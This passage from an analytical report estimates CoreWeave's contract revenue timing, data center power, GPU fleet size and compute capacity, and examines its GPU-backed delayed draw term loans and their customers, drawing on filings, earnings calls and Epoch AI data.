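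This forecast lets us estimate when the older contracts will reach full delivery. Revenue for the last three quarters of 2026 should total about $11 billion. If nearly all of it comes from contracts CoreWeave already had in March, about $25 billion remains for the five quarters to March 2028, or $4.9 billion a quarter. The average for the following two years is $4.8 billion a quarter. Most of the capacity under those contracts would then be running by about the end of 2026, and revenue from them would stay level until 2030.

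Growth in 2027 would have to come mainly from newer contracts, such as the $32 billion signed in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue from the older contracts could still grow in 2027 if newer ones supplied much of the 2026 revenue. That would leave more of the $35.6 billion for 2027 and early 2028, and delivery under the older contracts would reach a higher peak.

The drop after March 2030 comes from contracts ending, such as OpenAI's first agreement, which expires in October 2030. CoreWeave can then rent the same GPUs to other customers, but the hardware will be several years old, and the H100 renewal is only one example of the price older GPUs might fetch.

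### What the contract values leave open

The OpenAI agreements and Meta's first order are worth "up to" a stated amount, so those amounts are maximums. OpenAI owes the full sum only if CoreWeave delivers the capacity and keeps it available as promised. The announcements give no minimum that OpenAI must pay if CoreWeave falls short. CoreWeave values Meta's 2026 order at "approximately $21 billion", without "up to", but the same delivery and availability conditions apply.

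Take-or-pay terms protect CoreWeave if a customer needs fewer GPUs than expected, but much less if the customer runs out of money. *Primary documents*, an online collection of source texts, reproduces a risk factor in which CoreWeave warns that private companies such as OpenAI may be more likely to become insolvent. In November 2025, CoreWeave's chief financial officer, Nitin Agrawal, said that more than 60% of backlog came from investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider fairly unlikely to default.

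Either side can terminate the Meta agreement for cause, which usually means a serious breach by the other. CoreWeave's summary of the agreement includes no right to terminate without cause, but CoreWeave warns that the summary is incomplete. The full agreement, which CoreWeave attached to an 8-K in September 2025, determines whether Meta could terminate over a long construction delay.

CoreWeave's 8-K on the 2026 Meta order gives dollar figures and dates but not the number of GPUs, chip type, location or hourly price. CoreWeave may also have redacted these details from the full agreements. Without an hourly price, the same sum could represent very different amounts of hardware. For example, $1 billion would rent about 57,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour, but about 29,000 at $4.

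### The data center delay of 2025

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave reported that its backlog had nearly doubled in three months. The total was well above $50 billion, which was Wall Street's benchmark according to Gerut (2025). On that day's earnings call, Intrator said that delays by an outside data center developer would affect the fourth quarter.

CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast to between $5.05 billion and $5.15 billion and its planned capital spending to between $12 billion and $14 billion. StatementDog's *CoreWeave Inc (CRWV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025), a Chinese-language record of the earnings call, attributes both cuts mainly to the developer's delays. It adds that CoreWeave expected to record the delayed revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

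CoreWeave counts infrastructure as capital spending only when it enters service, and until then records it as construction in progress. That item grew by $2.8 billion in the third quarter, to $6.9 billion, and Agrawal called the increase a direct result of the delay. At least part of the reduction in the spending figure therefore came from infrastructure that CoreWeave had already started to pay for but could not yet use.

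The delay did not reduce the backlog, because the affected customer agreed to accept its capacity later and move the end of the contract back, which preserved the full contract value. For investors, the revenue would arrive later. But an AI laboratory that had planned to train a model on those GPUs in late 2025 would have had to wait or find others. Backlog adds up revenue over several years, so it may not change when capacity is a few months late, though a delay that long can matter a great deal in a race between laboratories.

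CoreWeave's share price fell 16.3% the next day, according to Kessler Topaz, a law firm that represents shareholders. The firm links the fall to news that the delay might affect several of the developer's data centers instead of one.

In December, the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Core Scientific, which CoreWeave had tried to buy until the deal collapsed in October. Robbins Geller, another shareholder law firm, summarizes a complaint against CoreWeave that cites the article. According to that summary, the article reported that bad weather had delayed a cluster intended for OpenAI in Denton, Texas, by several months. It also reported that Core Scientific had begun warning of delays nine months before CoreWeave cut its forecast. If that is correct, the warnings started in about February 2025, before the IPO.

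An investor, Raymond Masaitis, filed a proposed class action in federal court in New Jersey on 12 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026), he alleges that CoreWeave promised more data center capacity than it could deliver. He also accuses the company of playing down the risk of relying on a single data center supplier, according to the news aggregator Particle News. As of early 2026, the court had not certified a class, and the allegations were unproven.

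CoreWeave's own figures give some support to both sides on how much it relied on Core Scientific. The company told investors in November 2025 that no data center provider accounted for more than about 20% of its contracted power. But its leases with Core Scientific covered about 590 megawatts, as much as all the power then active in CoreWeave's data centers. Its growth over the next year could have depended on Core Scientific far more than the 20% figure suggests. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents, court filings may reveal when CoreWeave expected particular sites to open and when it learned they would be late.

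## Reported GPU counts and megawatts

CoreWeave reported in its prospectus that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs in 32 data centers at the end of 2024. It has since described its growth mainly in terms of electric power. In September 2026, its data centers had more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW), nearly five times as much as at the time of the GPU count. That could power roughly 700,000 to 1.2 million GPUs, depending mainly on which models CoreWeave bought.

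| Date | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | more than 360 MW | about 1.3 GW |
| September 2025 | about 590 MW | 2.9 GW |
| December 2025 | more than 850 MW | about 3.1 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW |
| September 2026 | more than 1.7 GW | more than 4.6 GW |

CoreWeave gave the September 2025 and June 2026 figures on earnings calls (CoreWeave, 2025; *Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). The other figures come from its prospectus, its 10-K for 2025 and its latest results release.

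In the business description of its 10-K for 2025, CoreWeave gave only the number of data centers, which had risen to 43, and their power, without updating the GPU count. It also reported megawatts but no GPU count in the highlights of its results release for the third quarter of 2026, as did executives in their prepared remarks that August.

CoreWeave names the generations of Nvidia hardware it runs but does not say in these documents how many GPUs it has of each. The generations range from Ampere (2020, including the A100) through Hopper (including the H100) to Blackwell and the new Rubin. The business description places the 43 data centers in six countries across the United States, Canada and Europe but does not list power or hardware by site.

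### Power, buildings and working GPUs

In its prospectus, CoreWeave uses "data center" to mean all or part of a data center that it leases or owns and that is receiving active power. Two companies renting halls in the same building could therefore each count a data center there. The number of data centers is also a poor guide to capacity, since CoreWeave added only 11 in 2025 but more than doubled its active power.

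Active power can come online before the GPUs it will supply. In June 2026, CoreWeave added more than 300 MW, a fifth of the 1.5 GW it had at the end of that month. Agrawal, the chief financial officer, said on the August call that construction in progress had risen from $9.6 billion to $11.9 billion during the second quarter. He expected CoreWeave to put a lot of equipment into service early in the third quarter, because much of the power had arrived so late in the second. An estimate of running GPUs based on all 1.5 GW at the end of June would therefore have included many that customers could not yet use.

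Contracted power is a less direct measure of installed hardware than active power. About 2.9 GW of the 4.6 GW that CoreWeave had secured by September 2026 was not yet active. That included 360 MW in Indonesia, which the company told investors in August would start to come online in about 18 months. The contracted total excludes more than 1.5 GW of additional power that CoreWeave said in August it could get from land it held, options to expand existing sites and letters of intent.

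Past figures give a rough idea of the delay between contracting power and using it. CoreWeave had about 1.3 GW under contract at the end of 2024, and its active power passed that level about a year and a half later, in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the power active by then came from newer contracts, so the slowest of the 2024 sites may have taken longer.

### Power per GPU

Dividing 360 MW by 250,000 GPUs gives 1.44 kilowatts (kW) per GPU. CoreWeave stated both numbers as minimums, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

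Nvidia rates the H100 at a maximum of 700 watts, about half of CoreWeave's power per GPU. The rest goes to the server's other processors and memory, and to networking, storage, cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that an AI data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. That would be 1.4 kW per H100, within 3% of CoreWeave's figure.

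The close match doesn't show whether CoreWeave includes cooling in its active power. Nvidia's own server for eight H100s, the DGX H100, draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per GPU. Networking and storage could bring that to 1.44 kW without any cooling. CoreWeave also had older GPUs. The A100 is rated at up to 400 watts, so a fleet with many A100s would have needed less than 360 MW, and some of the power would have been unused until new equipment was installed.

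Nvidia rates its Blackwell GPUs higher, at up to 1,200 watts in GB200 systems and up to 1,400 watts in the newer GB300 systems. Epoch's rule of doubling the rating gives 2.4 kW and 2.8 kW per GPU. Those figures may be too high because Nvidia puts 72 of the GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. A GB200 rack draws about 120 kW, or 1.67 kW per GPU. If networking and storage add 13%, the same increase as from 1.28 kW to 1.44 kW for an H100, the total is about 1.9 kW per GPU.

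### A range for September 2026

If CoreWeave's 250,000 GPUs from 2024 still use 360 MW, and the remaining 1,340 MW powers only newer Blackwell GPUs that need 2.4 kW each, the company has added about 560,000 GPUs and now runs about 810,000.

The next step is to convert GPU counts into operations per second. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models often use. Epoch AI converts other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their maximum 8-bit speeds. A Blackwell GPU reaches about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so it counts as 2.5 H100s. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, and Epoch considers it most accurate for training, where computing speed is usually the limiting factor.

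| GPUs added since 2024 | Power per added GPU | Total GPUs | H100-equivalents | Maximum 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Hopper | 1.4 kW | 1.21 million | 1.21 million | 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Half the power to each generation | 1.4 and 2.4 kW | 1.01 million | 1.43 million | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| All Blackwell | 2.4 kW | 0.81 million | 1.65 million | 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
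| All Blackwell, lower power use | 1.9 kW | 0.96 million | 2.01 million | 4.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| All Blackwell, higher power use | 2.8 kW | 0.73 million | 1.45 million | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The mix of generations has the largest effect on the number of GPUs. Replacing Hopper with Blackwell at 2.4 kW per GPU lowers the total by a third, from 1.21 million to 0.81 million, but raises total computing speed by more than a third. The power each Blackwell GPU needs affects computing speed slightly more than the mix does. If all the added GPUs are Blackwell, the total varies with that power from 1.45 million to 2.01 million H100-equivalents.

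Blackwell GPUs probably use most of the added power. CoreWeave added about 850 of the 1,340 MW in the first nine months of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that by January, Nvidia was earning most of its AI revenue from the B300, the GPU in GB300 systems, and less than 10% from the H100. A company buying at that time was unlikely to fill its new halls with H100s. The most likely total is therefore about 0.7 million to 1.0 million GPUs, with the combined speed of 1.4 million to 2.0 million H100s.

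The estimates leave out Rubin GPUs. CoreWeave reported in November 2026 that it was running several racks of them, which is too few to change the totals much. By 2027 the same method will need separate power and speed figures for Rubin.

If CoreWeave had not yet installed any working Blackwell GPUs in the 200 MW it added in the third quarter of 2026, the total would drop by about 80,000 GPUs, or 10%. Some installed GPUs also serve as spares. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps notes on cloud companies, writes that CoreWeave guarantees each customer access to perhaps 95% of its cluster in any month.

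CoreWeave's prospectus also cites evidence that AI systems typically reach only 35% to 45% of their theoretical maximum speed, because GPUs spend time waiting for data or recovering from failures. CoreWeave uses this range to argue for its own software, so it has a reason to stress the waste. At 40%, a fleet equal to 1.65 million H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> useful operations per second instead of 3.3 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

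### Checking the estimate against equipment costs

CoreWeave's balance sheet offers a partial check, because most of its property and equipment is GPUs. Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026) gives the total for June 2026 as $46.7 billion. That figure would normally include construction in progress, which CoreWeave reported as $11.9 billion. Subtracting it leaves $34.8 billion of equipment in service.

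CoreWeave's spending gives only an approximate cost per megawatt, because the company may pay for equipment in one year and switch on the power for it in another. In 2024 it spent $8.7 billion while adding about 290 MW, or $30 million per megawatt. For 2026 it forecasts $37 billion to $39 billion of capital spending and about 1 GW of added active power, or $37 million to $39 million per megawatt. Newer GPUs and rising component prices could both explain the increase.

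At $30 million to $38 million per megawatt, $34.8 billion of equipment would fill between 0.9 GW and 1.2 GW. CoreWeave had 1.5 GW of active power at the time, up from about 1.2 GW before the June additions. Part of the difference comes from depreciation, since a balance sheet lists equipment at its depreciated value rather than its purchase price. The rest is consistent with Agrawal's account that power arrived before the equipment. About 1.2 GW is therefore a better starting point than 1.5 GW for estimating GPUs in June 2026. At 2.4 kW per Blackwell GPU, that gives about 500,000 GPUs in service.

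Estimating the number of GPUs directly from cost requires a price per GPU. At $38 million per megawatt, a GPU that needs 2.4 kW would account for about $91,000 of equipment, and one that needs 1.9 kW for about $72,000. These amounts also cover items such as servers, cables and storage, so the list price of a GPU alone would not show which estimate is closer to the actual figure. CoreWeave pledges GPUs to its lenders, so its loan agreements may contain more detail about the hardware.

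### Checking the estimate against revenue

Revenue per megawatt can show whether the power figures are plausible. CoreWeave's revenue was $3,661 million in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $14.6 billion. Its active power averaged about 1.6 GW, estimated as the midpoint of the figures for the start and end of the quarter. That comes to about $9.2 million per megawatt per year.

Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling share prices, published the same figure, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). He noted that it had fallen from a year earlier and used it to question whether CoreWeave's growth pays off. His interest in a lower share price doesn't affect the arithmetic, which anyone can repeat for other periods.

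| Period | Annualized revenue | Average active power | Revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | 215 MW | $8.8 million |
| Q3 2025 | $5.5 billion | 530 MW | $10.3 million |
| Q2 2026 | $10.3 billion | 1,250 MW | $8.2 million |
| Q3 2026 | $14.6 billion | 1,600 MW | $9.2 million |

Revenue per megawatt of active power stayed between about $8 million and $10 million while total revenue grew almost eightfold. This makes a large error in the power figures less likely, because if CoreWeave had greatly exaggerated its active power in one period, the ratio should have dropped sharply in that period. The dip in the second quarter of 2026 is probably due in part to the timing of new capacity. Averaging the opening and closing figures treats power as though it grew evenly, but more than 300 of the nearly 500 MW added that quarter came in June and could have earned very little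 before the quarter ended.

The fall from $10.3 million to $9.2 million is harder to interpret. Customers may have paid less for each megawatt of capacity, as Chanos's argument implies, or more of the power may have had no GPUs installed yet. Only the second explanation would mean that there are fewer GPUs than the power suggests.

The number of GPUs can't be calculated from revenue because CoreWeave does not publish its average hourly price. Annual revenue of $14.6 billion would require an average of about $2.07 an hour from each of 810,000 GPUs, or about $1.39 from each of 1.21 million. CoreWeave also earns revenue from storage, networking, software and ordinary processors, which Agrawal put at more than $400 million a year in August 2026, about 4% of annualized second-quarter revenue.

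Recent price increases will make it harder to estimate GPU counts from revenue, because revenue can rise without CoreWeave adding GPUs. CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% in July 2026 and by another 10% later in the quarter. According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), the company said rental prices for its older Ampere and Hopper GPUs rose by 30% to 50% from the previous quarter. Most customers have multi-year contracts, so much of CoreWeave's revenue will reflect the higher prices only as those contracts are renewed.

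### Satellite images and permits

All the checks so far use CoreWeave's own numbers. Satellite images can provide independent evidence, but only for individual sites.

Epoch AI looks for large AI data centers in news reports and satellite images. It then studies commercial satellite images, building permits and company disclosures for each site, and uses models to estimate the site's power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is especially useful because satellites can see it on roofs or beside the buildings. TechSpot reported that Epoch's researchers identify the type of cooling and count the units and their fans. Their model then estimates how much heat the equipment can remove, which indicates how much power the building is designed to use.

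Epoch's researchers warn that capacity estimates based on cooling equipment can vary by a factor of two depending on fan speed, so the same equipment might serve a 100 MW site or a 200 MW one. Permits and company statements can narrow the range, but an estimate that uses a company's statement is no longer fully independent of it.

These satellite images are hard to compare with CoreWeave's total. CoreWeave rents much of its space, sometimes only part of a building, and the images don't show which tenant's servers are inside, so adding up the sites Epoch covers could include other tenants' space. The sum would also miss many of CoreWeave's smaller sites, because Epoch concentrates on the largest ones and CoreWeave's 43 data centers averaged only about 20 MW each at the end of 2025.

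Images of a single large site can still reveal details that CoreWeave's filings do not. During the 2025 delay, an observer could have used them to check whether the cooling equipment was in place at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas. That would have shown whether the building could be ready on time, months before CoreWeave cut its forecast, but not whether the GPUs had arrived.

Outsiders cannot easily repeat all of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyze the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images in its data center model but sells the results to companies instead of publishing them.

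### Estimates from chip sales

Another approach is to start with the chips that manufacturers sell and work out who bought them. Epoch AI's dataset on chip owners covers purchases from early 2022 to the end of 2025 and includes chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. For Nvidia, Epoch starts from Nvidia's statement that its four or five largest customers supply about half of its data center revenue. Epoch uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among the large cloud companies, then adjusts each company's share based on its capital spending.

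This method measures the whole market better than it measures a company of CoreWeave's size. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts CoreWeave among the "other" owners, which it does not fully break down. Epoch describes CoreWeave as the largest neocloud, with 850 MW of active capacity, but the same figure appears in CoreWeave's annual report, so it probably came from the company and is not independent confirmation.

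The global total allows a plausibility check on CoreWeave's figures. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that all AI chips sold so far had the combined speed of more than 15 million H100s. CoreWeave's 850 MW at the end of 2025 would have supported 600,000 H100-equivalents if everything it added that year was Hopper, or 760,000 if it was all Blackwell at 2.4 kW. That is 4% to 5% of the world total, and about 14% to 17% of the computing power that the five largest cloud companies do not own. Both shares are reasonable for the largest neocloud, but the test is weak because they would have looked wrong only if CoreWeave's figures had been several times too high.

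Epoch's power estimate provides a separate check on the conversion. The Decoder reported that the 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 GW, or about 0.67 kW each. That is close to the H100's rating of 0.7 kW, so it probably covers only the chips. Doubling it to account for the rest of the data center gives 1.33 kW, at which 1.7 GW would support about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. This is near the low end of the table's range, as expected if CoreWeave's hardware is newer than the world average.

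Epoch AI also estimates how much compute the leading developers use, as opposed to how much they own. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from companies including CoreWeave. Adding the two datasets together would therefore count some GPUs twice. Each developer's estimates come with 90% confidence intervals. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that Epoch gets these by running its model many times with different plausible inputs. The estimates don't show which cloud company supplied the capacity, so they can't be used to work out how much of CoreWeave's fleet OpenAI uses.

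### Lists of individual clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 publicly disclosed systems from 2019 to 2025, which it estimates made up 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. The largest system in the dataset as of March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. CoreWeave's ratio from three months earlier was close to this, at 1.44 kW, which supports using it for hardware of that period.

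Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), a newer list, shows how much such work can miss. It counted 100,128 GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems that had gone into operation worldwide, including one CoreWeave cluster of 8,192. But the power CoreWeave added from the end of 2024 to June 2026 would have supported about 475,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 350,000 without the power added in June. Even if Hopper GPUs used half of that smaller amount of power, CoreWeave alone would have had about 175,000 Blackwell GPUs, more than the index counted worldwide.

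The index is more likely to be incomplete than CoreWeave's figures are to be wrong by that much. It depends on companies announcing their clusters, and a cloud company may have no reason to announce one it built for a single customer. Nvidia was also earning most of its AI revenue from the B300 months before the index appeared, so more than about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs must have been in use, unless a huge number were still in warehouses or being installed.

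### The size of a single cluster

A training run needs GPUs that can exchange data very quickly, so developers usually put them in one cluster with its own high-speed network. Readers cannot work out the size of CoreWeave's largest cluster from the total of 250,000 GPUs it reported for 2024. That total averages about 7,800 per data center, but the sites differ in size. CoreWeave's annual report describes small facilities near users for running finished models and larger ones for training, with many designed to grow from tens to hundreds of megawatts.

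The only cluster size in the prospectus is an example. CoreWeave says that a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber cable and around 80,000 fiber connections. CoreWeave uses the example to show how hard such clusters are to build and does not say that it owns one. At 1.44 kW per GPU, such a cluster would need about 46 MW, roughly an eighth of CoreWeave's active power at the time.

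CoreWeave published results on MLPerf, a standard speed test, for the cluster of 8,192 GPUs in Air Street's index. At 2.8 kW per GPU, the cluster would need only about 23 MW. But a company can run MLPerf on part of a larger system, so the result establishes only a minimum size for CoreWeave's largest cluster.

This leaves a wide range for the compute used in a training run. A developer that trained a model on H100s for 90 days, using 16-bit numbers and getting 40% of the maximum speed, would perform about 1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations with 32,000 GPUs and about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> with all 250,000 of CoreWeave's GPUs. The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. Only the larger result follows from CoreWeave's total, and it is an upper limit that probably no customer reached, because the GPUs were spread over 32 data centers and served many customers at once.

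Even satellite images of a whole campus would leave the size of a cluster uncertain. Epoch AI groups neighboring buildings into one data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator, usually within about 10 kilometers of each other. It notes that these buildings may or may not be networked together. Two buildings with 50,000 GPUs each could hold one cluster of 100,000 or several smaller ones.

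Lockwood's notes describe CoreWeave as renting out whole clusters for fixed terms, so the company must know the size of each one. Cluster size still would not reveal the size of a training run, because a customer can divide its cluster among several experiments or switch part of it to serving users. CoreWeave promotes its software for running both kinds of work on the same machines. A large developer can also rent from several cloud companies and split a run between sites if the connections are fast enough, in which case CoreWeave might know only its own part of the run.

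## Loans secured on GPUs and customer contracts

CoreWeave buys much of its hardware with delayed draw term loans (DDTLs), each tied to the contracts of one or more customers. Each loan's terms link a sum of money to a block of GPUs and the customers who will use them, a link that readers can't make from total revenue or total megawatts. CoreWeave arranged seven of these loans between 2023 and August 2026, and an eighth followed in December. These loans are only part of its debt, which reached about $46.9 billion in September 2026.

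### How a delayed draw term loan works

CoreWeave first signs a contract with a customer, then sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and own the GPUs used to fulfill it. Lenders agree to lend the subsidiary up to a set amount, which it draws in stages as it buys and installs equipment. Once the GPUs are running, the customer's payments cover the interest and repay the loan. The investor newsletter *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined seven of the agreements and found that the cash from each deal goes to that deal's own lenders first. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take over its assets.

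CoreWeave described the terms of one such loan, DDTL 4.0, in its 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026. The subsidiary can draw on the loan until 30 June 2027 and pays 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. The purchase price of the equipment and the forecast cash from the project both limit how much it can borrow. It must keep enough cash to cover about three months of interest, principal and operating expenses. Repayment can start early for any data center site that misses its delivery date, so the lenders must have a delivery schedule for each site, which CoreWeave does not publish.

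The loans differ in what lenders can claim if a project fails. DDTL 4.0 is non-recourse, which means that, apart from limited guarantees, its lenders can claim repayment only from the subsidiary. CoreWeave itself guarantees DDTL 5.5, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). That loan also has a covenant requiring the subsidiary's cash available for debt payments to be at least 1.35 times the payments due, starting no later than the end of 2026. A borrower that breaches such a covenant has to negotiate a waiver or risk having to repay the loan early.

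### The loans from 2023 to 2026

Each loan is secured on the subsidiary's assets, mainly its GPUs and customer contracts. Interest on the newer loans is a margin over the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a US benchmark for short-term borrowing. The effective rates in the table come from the 10-Q and include fees and discounts.

| Loan | Size | Interest | Matures | Moody's rating | Customers behind it |
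|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 (2023) | $2.3 billion | 15% effective | March 2028 | – | – |
| DDTL 2.0 (2024) | $7.6 billion | 11% effective | August 2030 | – | – |
| DDTL 2.1 (by end of 2025) | at least $3.0 billion | 9% effective | March 2031 | – | Microsoft and OpenAI (reported) |
| DDTL 3.0 (July 2025) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 4%; 9% effective | August 2030 | – | OpenAI |
| DDTL 4.0 (March 2026) | $8.5 billion | SOFR + 2.25% or about 5.9% fixed; 7% effective | March 2032 | A3 | Meta (reported) |
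| DDTL 5.0 (May 2026) | $3.1 billion | SOFR + 4.5% | late 2031 | Ba2 | Two large customers, not named |
| DDTL 5.5 (August 2026) | $2.6 billion | SOFR + 5.5% | September 2031 | Ba2 | Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading (reported) |
| Loan of December 2026 | $4.35 billion | benchmark + 3% | 2032 | investment grade | Meta (reported) |

Only one of CoreWeave's 2025 and 2026 announcements of these loans named a customer. In it, CoreWeave (2025) said that DDTL 3.0 would pay for equipment to serve OpenAI, and quoted OpenAI's chief financial officer. *CoreWeave* by Cape Fear Advisors (2026) cites press reports for the names of the customers behind DDTL 2.1 and DDTL 4.0. The Energy Mag attributes the three names for DDTL 5.5 to Bloomberg. Details of the December loan come from unnamed sources quoted by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*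 (2026).

### Matching loans to contracts

A loan's maturity can help identify the contract behind it. When DDTL 3.0 closed in July 2025, OpenAI had made two commitments to CoreWeave, one ending in April 2029 and the other in October 2030. The loan matures in August 2030. CoreWeave (2026) said that the contracts behind its DDTLs before 5.5 last until the debt matures. The longer commitment is more likely to be behind DDTL 3.0, because the shorter one ends more than a year before the loan matures.

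The balance of DDTL 3.0 also gives some idea of when OpenAI's hardware arrived. By the end of December 2025, five months after closing the loan, CoreWeave had drawn only $340 million, or 13% of the limit. By the end of March 2026 it had drawn $1.7 billion, or 65%. This timing fits the reported delay of several months at OpenAI's cluster in Denton, Texas. The match is not proof, because CoreWeave has not said which sites the loan covers, and it could have paid for equipment with other money and drawn the loan later. Still, the balance is CoreWeave's only regular disclosure that tracks hardware spending for a single named AI laboratory each quarter.

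The contract behind DDTL 4.0 is harder to identify. CoreWeave said only that the loan would finance services it had already agreed to provide to a "leading AI enterprise". The customer is reportedly Meta. If so, the contract is probably Meta's September 2025 order, worth up to $14.2 billion, because Meta signed its $21 billion order on 31 March 2026, a day after CoreWeave signed the loan. The main part of the September order ends in 2031, before the loan matures, so the loan may also cover optional capacity that Meta could keep until April 2032.

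DDTL 5.5 gives a rare limit on the amount of hardware behind an Anthropic contract. According to Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave told investors in November 2026 that its contract loans can cover 70% to 100% of the related capital spending. The $2.6 billion loan would then correspond to $2.6 billion to $3.7 billion of spending. At the $38 million per megawatt implied by CoreWeave's 2026 forecasts, that is about 70 to 100 MW for all three reported customers together. Anthropic may also have capacity that CoreWeave financed through another loan or in some other way.

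The contracts behind DDTL 5.5 last about three years on average. Those behind the earlier loans had to run longer, up to about six years for DDTL 4.0. Revenue figures alone don't show this difference, because revenue is recorded the same way whether a customer can leave in 2029 or is committed until 2032. Hardware under the shorter contracts could pass to a different user before the end of the decade.

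### What credit ratings show about the customers

Moody's gave DDTL 4.0 a rating of A3, three steps above the lowest investment grade, while CoreWeave itself is rated below investment grade, as Mint's *Why this American stock skyrocketed 25% but plunged 6% later* (2026) notes. The lenders have almost no claim on the rest of CoreWeave, so the high rating must come mainly from the customer's ability to pay and the protections in the loan. This supports the report that the customer is Meta, because a loan backed by a contract with a private laboratory that is still losing money would be very unlikely to get such a rating.

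Lenders charged CoreWeave more for DDTL 5.0, where the customers had weaker credit. CoreWeave (2026) said that the loan would finance equipment for two large customers without investment-grade ratings. Moody's rated the loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and its floating-rate margin was twice what lenders had charged on DDTL 4.0 two months earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic both fit CoreWeave's description of the customers, but other companies could too, and CoreWeave redacted the names in the agreement it filed.

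Lenders can also advance less against a contract when they trust the customer less. Under DDTL 2.1, according to Cape Fear Advisors, they advance 90% against one class of contract, reportedly Microsoft's, and 75% against another, reportedly OpenAI's. For every $1 billion the lenders count, CoreWeave would have to find $100 million elsewhere for a Microsoft contract and $250 million for an OpenAI contract. The same amount of borrowing therefore corresponds to more hardware when the customer has weaker credit.

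The largest gap in borrowing costs is between contract loans and CoreWeave's own bonds. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that yields on some of the bonds had recently passed 16%. In the same month, CoreWeave expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on its next investment-grade loan. When that loan closed in December, investors had ordered more than $10 billion of it, over twice the amount on offer. They were evidently much more confident in Meta's payments and the pledged GPUs than in CoreWeave as a whole.

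Even with Meta as the customer, lenders face the risk that CoreWeave delivers late. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave provides the capacity. The margin on the December loan was 0.75 percentage points higher than on DDTL 4.0, although both loans reportedly depend on Meta. A rating or interest rate therefore reflects CoreWeave's performance and market conditions as well as the customer's finances.

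CoreWeave described DDTL 5.0 as the first loan of its kind that it had sold to a broad group of investors, who can trade it among themselves. Readers may now be able to use the loan's price to follow lenders' views between quarterly reports. A sharp fall could be an early sign of trouble at one of the two customers or of a delay in their hardware, but it could equally come from a general rise in interest rates.

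### From a loan to a number of GPUs

DDTL 4.0, at $8.5 billion, is large enough to be a useful example. If the loan covers all the related capital spending, the total is $8.5 billion. If it covers 70%, the total is $12.1 billion. Dividing each total by $38 million per megawatt gives the power the equipment would need. The last column assumes all the GPUs are Nvidia Blackwell models, which need an estimated 1.9 to 2.8 kW each, including networking and cooling.

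| Share of spending the loan covers | Total spending | Power | Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $8.5 billion | 224 MW | 80,000 to 118,000 |
| 85% | $10.0 billion | 263 MW | 94,000 to 138,000 |
| 70% | $12.1 billion | 320 MW | 114,000 to 168,000 |

The loan would therefore pay for most or all of the cost of about 80,000 to 170,000 GPUs. Uncertainty about the power per GPU contributes slightly more to that range than uncertainty about the share of spending the loan covers. The subsidiary can draw on the loan until mid-2027, so some of the equipment may be Rubin GPUs, which would differ in price and power.

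If Meta's contract is the one behind the loan, it provides a separate check on the range in the table. The contract is worth $14.2 billion, or $2.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year over five to six years. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave earned about $9.2 million per megawatt, annualized. At that rate, the contract would occupy about 260 to 310 MW, which falls inside the range. A customer as large as Meta may well pay less than the average, in which case its contract would cover more power.

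The loan amount is the most CoreWeave can borrow, and the equipment arrives after the loan is signed. By the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had drawn $1.26 billion of DDTL 4.0, or 15% of the total. It could initially borrow up to about $7.5 billion, and the rest becomes available once the equipment is running reliably. Counting all the GPUs financed by the loan as in service in March would have been far too early for most of them.

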